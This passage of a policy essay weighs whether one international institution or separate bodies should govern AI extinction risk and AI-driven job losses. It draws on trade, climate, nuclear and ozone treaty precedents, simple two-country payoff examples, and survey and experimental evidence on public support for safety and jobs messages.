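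International AI institutions are also splitting into camps. In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) compared 15 AI institutions and agreements, including an organisation that China proposed in 2025. They found that Western-led bodies tend to admit countries with shared values and focus on rights and safety. The Chinese-proposed organisation would admit any sovereign state and focus on development. By June 2026 it had a name, a host city and a statement of purpose, but no published rules for decisions and no budget. Promoting development does not necessarily mean protecting jobs, and a country that wants more AI may not worry much about automation. Still, an institution covering both safety and economic effects would need members from both camps, and each camp already has an alternative to joining.

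The legal scholar Simon Chesterman thinks debates about design can distract from the question of power. His paper *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) argues that a few private companies make the most important decisions about frontier AI, and that the governments able to restrain them may have little incentive to do so together. Chesterman, who was principal researcher for the UN's advisory body on AI, recalls that when UN members discussed the subject in 2024 there was "no appetite and even less money" for an ambitious institution. Neither one institution nor two would help much if the US and Chinese governments refused to let inspectors in. But the shortage of money and goodwill favours asking for something small first.

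### Trade ministers send labour to the ILO

Governments faced a similar choice in December 1996, when trade ministers met in Singapore for the WTO's first ministerial conference. The WTO can authorise trade penalties against members that break its rules, and some ministers wanted it to take up basic labour standards, such as the bans on forced labour and child labour. IISD, a research institute that covered the meeting, reported that a few countries strongly supported this while many preferred to leave the subject to the ILO.

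In a declaration, WTO ministers called the ILO "the competent body to set and deal with" labour standards and rejected the use of those standards for protectionist purposes (WTO, 1996). According to the Los Angeles Times' *WTO's Small Step Forward on Workers' Rights*, supporters of labour standards hoped the text would eventually lead to enforceable rules. Ministers instead reaffirmed the declaration at Doha in 2001, as the Organization of American States records. The WTO says its councils and committees did no work on the subject.

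This is the best historical evidence for Ramos's worry. When trade and workers' rights were treated separately, trade rules went to an organisation that can penalise governments, while workers' rights went to one that mostly can't. If governments told an AI safety agency to leave jobs to the ILO, the same thing would probably happen again.

But the WTO couldn't handle trade and labour standards together in 1996, because so many countries opposed it. Poorer countries feared that richer ones would use labour standards as an excuse to keep out cheap goods. The Philippines might have the same fear about an AI institution with rules on protecting jobs, given American attempts to bring call-centre work home. It would presumably welcome an institution that paid its displaced workers. Smaller groups of countries have since linked trade to labour standards. Under the agreement between the United States,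 Mexico and Canada that took effect in 2020, a factory that denies its workers the right to organise can lose its tariff advantages.

### The slow progress of a just transition

Climate negotiators included workers in the Paris Agreement itself. They mentioned a "just transition" for the workforce in its preamble, meaning roughly that a coal miner whose mine closes should get help finding decent work. The preamble creates no duty to provide that help.

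Governments created a work programme on just transition at the COP27 climate conference in 2022. GI-ESCR's *Just Transition Negotiations at COP30* describes its early aim as creating spaces for sharing knowledge. At COP30 in November 2025, governments agreed to develop a just transition mechanism. Its purpose, as quoted by the advocacy group Third World Network, again includes knowledge-sharing, along with international cooperation and technical assistance. Four months later, C2ES's *Issues and Options for the Just Transition Mechanism* (2026) still treated the mechanism's objectives and scope as open questions.

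At COP31, in Antalya in November 2026, governments extended the work programme by three years and agreed to build the mechanism in stages. They will consider its operating arrangements at the next conference, in November 2027, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*. Daily Sabah's *COP31 adopts 46 climate decisions as Türkiye secures $26B* is more definite, saying the mechanism is scheduled to operate in 2027. Even if it does, miners will have waited 12 years since the Paris Agreement for a mechanism whose stated purpose doesn't include paying anyone. Governments could likewise mention workers in a safety treaty without committing to pay them.

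Antalya is also a recent test of bundling. The conference's overall text, the Antalya Pact, failed mainly because governments couldn't agree on its wording about fossil fuels. Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026) reports that African negotiators also complained about the pact's "single generic sentence" on just transition. Governments nonetheless adopted dozens of separate decisions, including the one on just transition. If they had put the mechanism for workers only in the pact, the dispute over fossil fuels would have blocked it. Separate decisions can fail too. *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026) lists several that did, including one on a programme for cutting emissions faster, but those failures didn't stop governments from adopting the others.

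### The agency that promotes and polices

Besides inspecting nuclear sites, the IAEA has helped countries use nuclear technology for electricity, medicine and farming since it opened in 1957. This help gives countries with no interest in weapons a reason to belong and to pay their dues. It also invites the suspicion that the agency will not police reactors strictly because it promotes their use. The US Congress had the same worry about the Atomic Energy Commission, and in 1974 it assigned promotion and regulation to separate agencies.

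The IAEA's worst failure probably resulted more from its inspectors' limited powers than from its additional role of promoting nuclear technology. After the 1991 Gulf War, its inspectors discovered a secret Iraqi weapons programme that their routine visits had missed. Those visits concentrated on sites that Iraq had declared. In 1997 the agency's board approved a protocol that gave inspectors wider powers in countries that accepted it.

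A joint AI institution would not obviously have this conflict, since protecting workers and preventing catastrophe are both reasons for caution, but its funding could create one. If a 5% levy on AI profits paid for the jobs fund, and safety inspectors blocked a model that would have made $10 billion a year in profit, displaced workers would lose $500 million a year. The institution's labour department would then have a reason to want the model released. Fixed contributions from governments would avoid this, but the institution would have to argue with finance ministries every year.

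### Paying countries to keep the rules

The Montreal Protocol has the most encouraging record of the four, and Chesterman calls it arguably the most successful environmental agreement in history. Its members created a fund in 1990 to pay poorer countries for the extra cost of giving up ozone-destroying chemicals. China and India had stayed out of the original deal, but China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Like state B, both thought the treaty would cost them more than it was worth until others offered to pay.

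The ozone fund pays for compliance with the treaty it belongs to. A refrigerator factory that changes its coolant needs new equipment, and an engineer can estimate its cost. The closest equivalent for AI would be money for country B to hire inspectors and run a regulator. Compensating B's call-centre workers would be a much larger and vaguer promise, because those workers lose their jobs whether or not B obeys the safety rules, and nobody can say exactly how many of the losses AI caused. The fund is therefore a precedent for paying countries to join a safety treaty, but a weaker one for basing the payments on job losses.

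Governments also added the fund three years after they signed the treaty. They didn't need to settle every question about money before they started reducing the chemicals.

### Designs in between

A sensible compromise would be a single assessment body and two rule-makers. The assessors would test models and collect employment data, then send their findings on dangerous capabilities to a safety agency and those on jobs to the ILO. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2024) already separates a commission that builds expert agreement from an organisation that sets safety standards, so adding a labour track would be fairly easy. The UN's scientific panel could do some of the assessment now, although it would need more money to test models itself.

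The design captures most of the savings from shared experts and data while keeping arguments about benefits from delaying those about laboratories. Its weakness, which the WTO's ministers demonstrated, is that governments could ignore even excellent reports from the labour track. *Governing in Complexity* finds that overlapping bodies are most robust when they have a hierarchical structure and major countries agree on common goals. A light version of that would be a rule requiring labour ministers to meet within six months and publish a response if the assessors report a large fall in employment in exposed occupations.

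The other compromise is to sign a safety treaty now and add a labour protocol later. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) examines the prospects for a framework convention on AI, under which countries usually agree on general principles first and add detailed protocols afterwards. When both countries gain 3 from the safety treaty, they can sign it at once, and they keep that gain even if they never agree on a fund.

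If B loses 2 from the safety treaty, it won't sign unless it trusts A to deliver the fund later. The fund is worth 6 to B, so B should sign if it thinks the chance of getting it is better than one in three. After watching the climate talks, B might reasonably think the chance is lower than that. A could reassure B by paying half of the fund at signing. That would cost A 1.5 and give B 3, leaving A with 3.5 and B with 1 even if the other half never arrived.

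B would also want a way to punish A for not paying the rest. Leaving the safety treaty would be simplest, but a treaty against runaway AI should be very hard to leave. The members could instead agree in advance that, if A hadn't ratified the labour protocol within, say, three years, its AI companies would pay a levy on their sales in every other member country. The United States has threatened to retaliate against digital taxes, so the original treaty would have to include its consent to this levy.

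## Does joining the two dangers win or lose public support?

Any of these treaties would need voters to accept it, at least in the democracies that would pay for it. People who want to regulate the two dangers together hope that fear of losing jobs, which is common and immediate, will win support for rules to prevent extinction, which most people rarely think about. Their critics worry that talk of extinction will draw attention away from workers. Surveys suggest that people can easily worry about both, but they provide much weaker evidence that people who fear for their jobs will support an international body.

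### The quarrel of 2023

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published the one-sentence statement for which Brauner and Chan had collected signatures. It put the danger of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and leading AI scientists and company heads signed it. In June a *Nature* editorial, "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", called such warnings fearmongering. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender, two critics of the AI industry, made a similar case in *Scientific American*.

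Some critics also suspected that talk of extinction suited AI companies. Warning that AI might end the world makes their products sound powerful and costs them nothing now, while a rule against biased hiring software would cost them money immediately.

In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk replied to *Nature* by asking why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into steps. One is that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which then draw attention away from present harm. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused the investment, which then made people worry about extinction.

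The critics had some influence in Britain. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, though it did not rule out catastrophe. The article also argues that neither camp had properly considered harm to the Global South.

Job displacement didn't fit neatly on either side in 2023. The critics mostly wrote about biased decisions, deepfake pornography and misinformation, which had already hurt people. Mass unemployment was still a forecast, and the evidence of job losses remains disputed.

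### What frightening headlines do

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether reading about extinction makes people care less about present harm. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons.

Some participants read the headlines and opening lines of five articles about AI as an existential threat. Others read five about immediate harms or five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they differed in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various harms. In the later studies, they also rated how likely each harm was within ten years and how large its impact would be.

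The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the average ratings. An asterisk marks changes that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for running many tests.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
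| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Five headlines moved people's view of existential harm by about a quarter of a point, a small but plausible effect for a few minutes' reading. The only sign of distraction from other worries was a fall of 0.42, which narrowly missed significance and wasn't reproduced in the larger third study. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that a true fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale would be hard to reconcile with the third study. So if extinction stories do crowd out readers' other worries, the effect is very small.

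However, the critics also worried about governments and research funders, who have limited time and money. A parliamentary committee that spends months on extinction risk has to postpone other work, even if individual readers can take on a new worry without dropping an old one. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise accepts Hoes and Gilardi's result for individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The experiment also grouped job losses with harms such as bias and misinformation, so it can't show the effect on concern about jobs alone.

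The critics have stronger evidence in the politics of 2026 than in the experiment, since Sanders and the British government both ended up with detailed proposals for dangerous AI but not for job losses. But ministers would still have had to respond to the year's break-ins and cyberattacks even if campaigners had not mentioned extinction.

### Many people expect job losses, but few make AI a priority

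Most Americans now expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. In June 2026 the Pew Research Center asked 3,488 American adults how AI would affect the number of jobs in the United States over the next 20 years. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, report that 71% expected fewer jobs, up from 64% in 2024. Among people under 30, the figure rose from 61% to 73%. Of all adults surveyed in 2026, 5% expected more jobs, 10% expected not much difference and 14% were not sure (Pew Research Center, *American Trends Panel Wave 195*, 2026).

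This is a prediction about the country over two decades. Someone can expect fewer jobs and still assume that their own is safe, or think that the government should not intervene.

Belief in extinction is less common but not rare. In a poll of 3,008 registered American voters from 29 May to 3 June 2026, 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. Since 25% of voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI, only about 2% thought it likely and did name AI. That is roughly 7% of those who thought extinction likely, barely more than the share among all voters. Believing that extinction is likely therefore seems to have almost no effect on whether voters treat AI as a top issue.

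People think of AI even less when nobody prompts them. Rethink Priorities (2024) asked 1,452 adults in Britain to list the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next 100 years. About 9% mentioned AI, and 58% mentioned climate change.

Unemployment is a much more familiar worry than existential risk. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) describes a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents considered the use of AI a lesser problem than war, climate change and unemployment, but 57% were concerned about its effect on jobs. Campaigners who start with jobs can therefore appeal to a concern that voters already have.

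Safety campaigners have much less trouble getting people to agree with them. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes an advocacy group's June poll of 1,007 likely American voters, which paired most policies with the strongest objection to them. In the poll, 82% said companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can show that it can be controlled, and 86% wanted a guaranteed off-switch for the most powerful systems. So safety rules can win a majority without any mention of jobs, but they lack voters who would punish a politician for ignoring them.

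### Which message makes people act?

Trippenbach and colleagues tried to find out what would create that urgency. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans 18 short messages on six themes, four at a time, and asked which was most compelling and which least. A message shown 100 times and chosen as most compelling 40 times and least compelling 10 times would score (40 − 10) / 100 = 0.3. Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk scored lowest, below those about inequality, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

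The scores are relative, so a message can come last and still be fairly persuasive. The study didn't measure whether any message increased support for a law, and three of the four researchers work for organisations that campaign or advise campaigners. Their focus groups also complicate the result, because people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

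In a British trial, reading about job losses made people more willing to act than reading about extinction, but less willing than reading about environmental harm. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), a post by a technology entrepreneur, summarises the randomised experiment, which the research group Social Change Lab ran in March with 3,467 adults. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, jobs 58 and extinction 14. Over a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, but the post doesn't say how many of them had read about each harm. The post should be read with some caution. It claims that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, but Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work for the foundation behind that figure, describe such concern as steady at around 60%.

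If safety campaigners only want a popular cause to help get their rules passed, water and electricity bills might serve them better than jobs. A petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town gathered more than 1,800 signatures, while PauseAI's largest protest against extinction risk, in London, drew about 300 people. Signing a petition is much easier than marching, but this one also stopped the data centre.

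Making job losses seem closer may not help either. In March 2024, Anil Menon and a colleague told some Americans that job-threatening AI would arrive in 2026, and told others 2030 or 2060. People who expected it soon were not significantly more alarmed, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*.

Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* contradicts the idea that extinction is a weak message. When its pollsters asked Americans to rate reasons not to develop advanced AI, the reasons with the most support concerned extinction, human enfeeblement and the concentration of power. Each finding suits the group that reported it, since the institute campaigns on extinction and Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to talk about other things. Both could be right, because extinction is an obvious reason not to build superintelligence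 but may not motivate people to write to their senators.

The best evidence for using both dangers in one message comes from focus groups that the research firm Engagious held with liberal and conservative Americans in July and August 2026. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends starting with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, moving to the attack on Hugging Face, and only then raising the risk of catastrophe. The script for the first round quoted warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which persuaded liberals fairly well but not conservatives. The second round's script replaced the quotations with an account of the attack, and both groups then found catastrophe plausible.

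Focus groups are small, and the firm changed other parts of the script between rounds, so nobody can be sure how much the new story contributed. The real incident seems to have mattered more than the opening about jobs. Participants in the first round also supported all six proposed policies whether or not they feared a catastrophe.

None of those six policies would help anyone who lost a job. They include government tests, incident reports, a kill switch and stronger export controls on chips. In *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises* (Fauchet, 2026), an engineering professor similarly writes that the most pressing danger for most families is losing their jobs, then asks for a global agreement to limit AI's capabilities. He hopes this would give workers time to adapt, but employers could go on replacing people with the models they already have, as the insurance office showed.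 A clerk who supported the agreement to save her job could feel cheated if she lost it anyway, and her support would be harder to win next time.

FrameWorks Institute's *Framing Social Implications of AI Toolkit* (2026) advises campaigners against one version of the joint message, which presents AI as an autonomous force threatening "humanity, jobs, and social life", because it hides the people who make decisions about AI. Sanders mostly avoids this problem by blaming billionaires. The institute based this advice on interviews, group discussions and surveys of 8,255 American adults, according to its *Methods Supplement* (2026).

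No published experiment appears to compare how much a jobs message, an extinction message and a combination of the two each increase support for an international treaty. Researchers could easily run one by showing each message to a separate group, showing a fourth group no message, and asking everyone the same question about the treaty. Until then, the claim that fear of job losses can win support for a treaty to prevent extinction is a reasonable guess.

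### How much do people want international rules?

People generally favor international rules on AI when pollsters don't ask them to give anything up. Ready Research's *AI Public Opinion Polling*, a compilation of polls up to August 2025, puts average support for international governance of AI at about 62%, across questions asked in ten countries. Support for a treaty averaged about 60%, but those questions were asked in only one country.

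For *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lundgren and Tallberg asked 14,239 adults in seven countries in December 2025 to choose between pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI. The proposals differed in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international. Respondents favored safety over innovation by 12 percentage points, but international rules over national ones by only about three.

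The preference for international rules was modest for AI in the workplace and stronger for AI in warfare. For the workplace, people didn't clearly prefer to have governments rather than technology firms write the rules. This fits the argument for treating the two dangers separately fairly well. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people want international rules most where the danger most obviously crosses borders, but the two researchers didn't ask about extinction or about one body for both dangers.

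The results by country are less encouraging for a treaty. People in Brazil, Britain, Germany, India and South Africa preferred international rules, but Americans had no clear preference and Chinese respondents preferred national rules. The United States and China are the two countries that any treaty on frontier AI needs most. Campaigners for a slowdown would also have to persuade people in Southeast Asia, who are among the world's most optimistic about AI, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

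### Allies who want different things

Opposition to superintelligence has united some unlikely allies. The signatories of the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence include Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser; and Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who has advised the Vatican on AI. Churches also have their own reasons for caring about work. Pope Leo XIV said in 2025 that he chose his name partly because Leo XIII had defended workers during the first industrial revolution, and that AI raised similar questions about human dignity and labour.

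Such a broad group can easily sign a short statement, but agreeing on a law is harder. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office named only one partner for the superintelligence ban, Casar, who is also on the left.

Unions share the coalition's distrust of AI companies, but they often want to protect jobs even from safe AI. A safety group might accept a superhuman AI screenwriter that always obeyed instructions, even though it would put writers out of work. Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023 and won limits on how studios could use AI, however safe it is. They did this through a contract with their employers, without a treaty or even a new law.

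The allies also disagree about who should make the rules. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, Democrats were more favourable to international coordination, while Republicans were 11 points more favourable to export controls. Engagious found that conservatives distrusted bureaucracy and preferred specific measures to "more regulation", while some liberals expected companies to flout the rules. Distrust of global institutions doesn't always lead people to reject a treaty. Some conservative men feared that China would race ahead if the United States restrained itself, and most of them supported a binding international agreement. They might accept inspectors in Chinese laboratories much more readily than a UN agency that took positions on American employment law.

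Raising the issue of jobs makes the disagreements worse because people also blame immigration and trade for job losses. Bannon wants to abolish the H-1B visa, which lets American companies hire skilled foreigners, while Sanders has criticised it but wants to reform it. On trade, fear for jobs can unite the American left and right against workers abroad. The bipartisan call-centre bill, for example, would hurt the workers whom a global jobs fund is supposed to help.

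Two popular policies can make an unpopular package. Suppose 60% of voters support a safety treaty, 60% support a jobs fund, and people back the package only if they like both parts. If the same people support both policies, the package gets 60%. If support for one is unrelated to support for the other, it gets 36%, and if the two groups of supporters overlap as little as possible, it gets only 20%. The package could do better if some voters cared enough about one policy to accept the other. Campaigners would need to know how many such voters there are, which they can't learn from separate polls on each policy.

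Associating the issue with one party could also drive away the other party's voters. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* warns the European left against a culture war in which it "owns the fear and the right owns the future". If preventing extinction became a left-wing cause because Sanders always mentioned the risk together with billionaires and layoffs, conservatives who would otherwise support an off-switch might oppose it.

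The hardest disagreement is over whether to slow AI down or share its profits. In June 2026 Trump and Sanders both proposed that the American public should own stakes in AI companies, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. The two rarely agree, and public ownership would probably be a popular answer to job losses. But suppose every adult received $2,000 a year from AI profits, and a pause in development would cut that to $1,000. Voters who now support a pause at no cost to themselves would have to decide whether they were worried enough about extinction to give up $1,000 a year.
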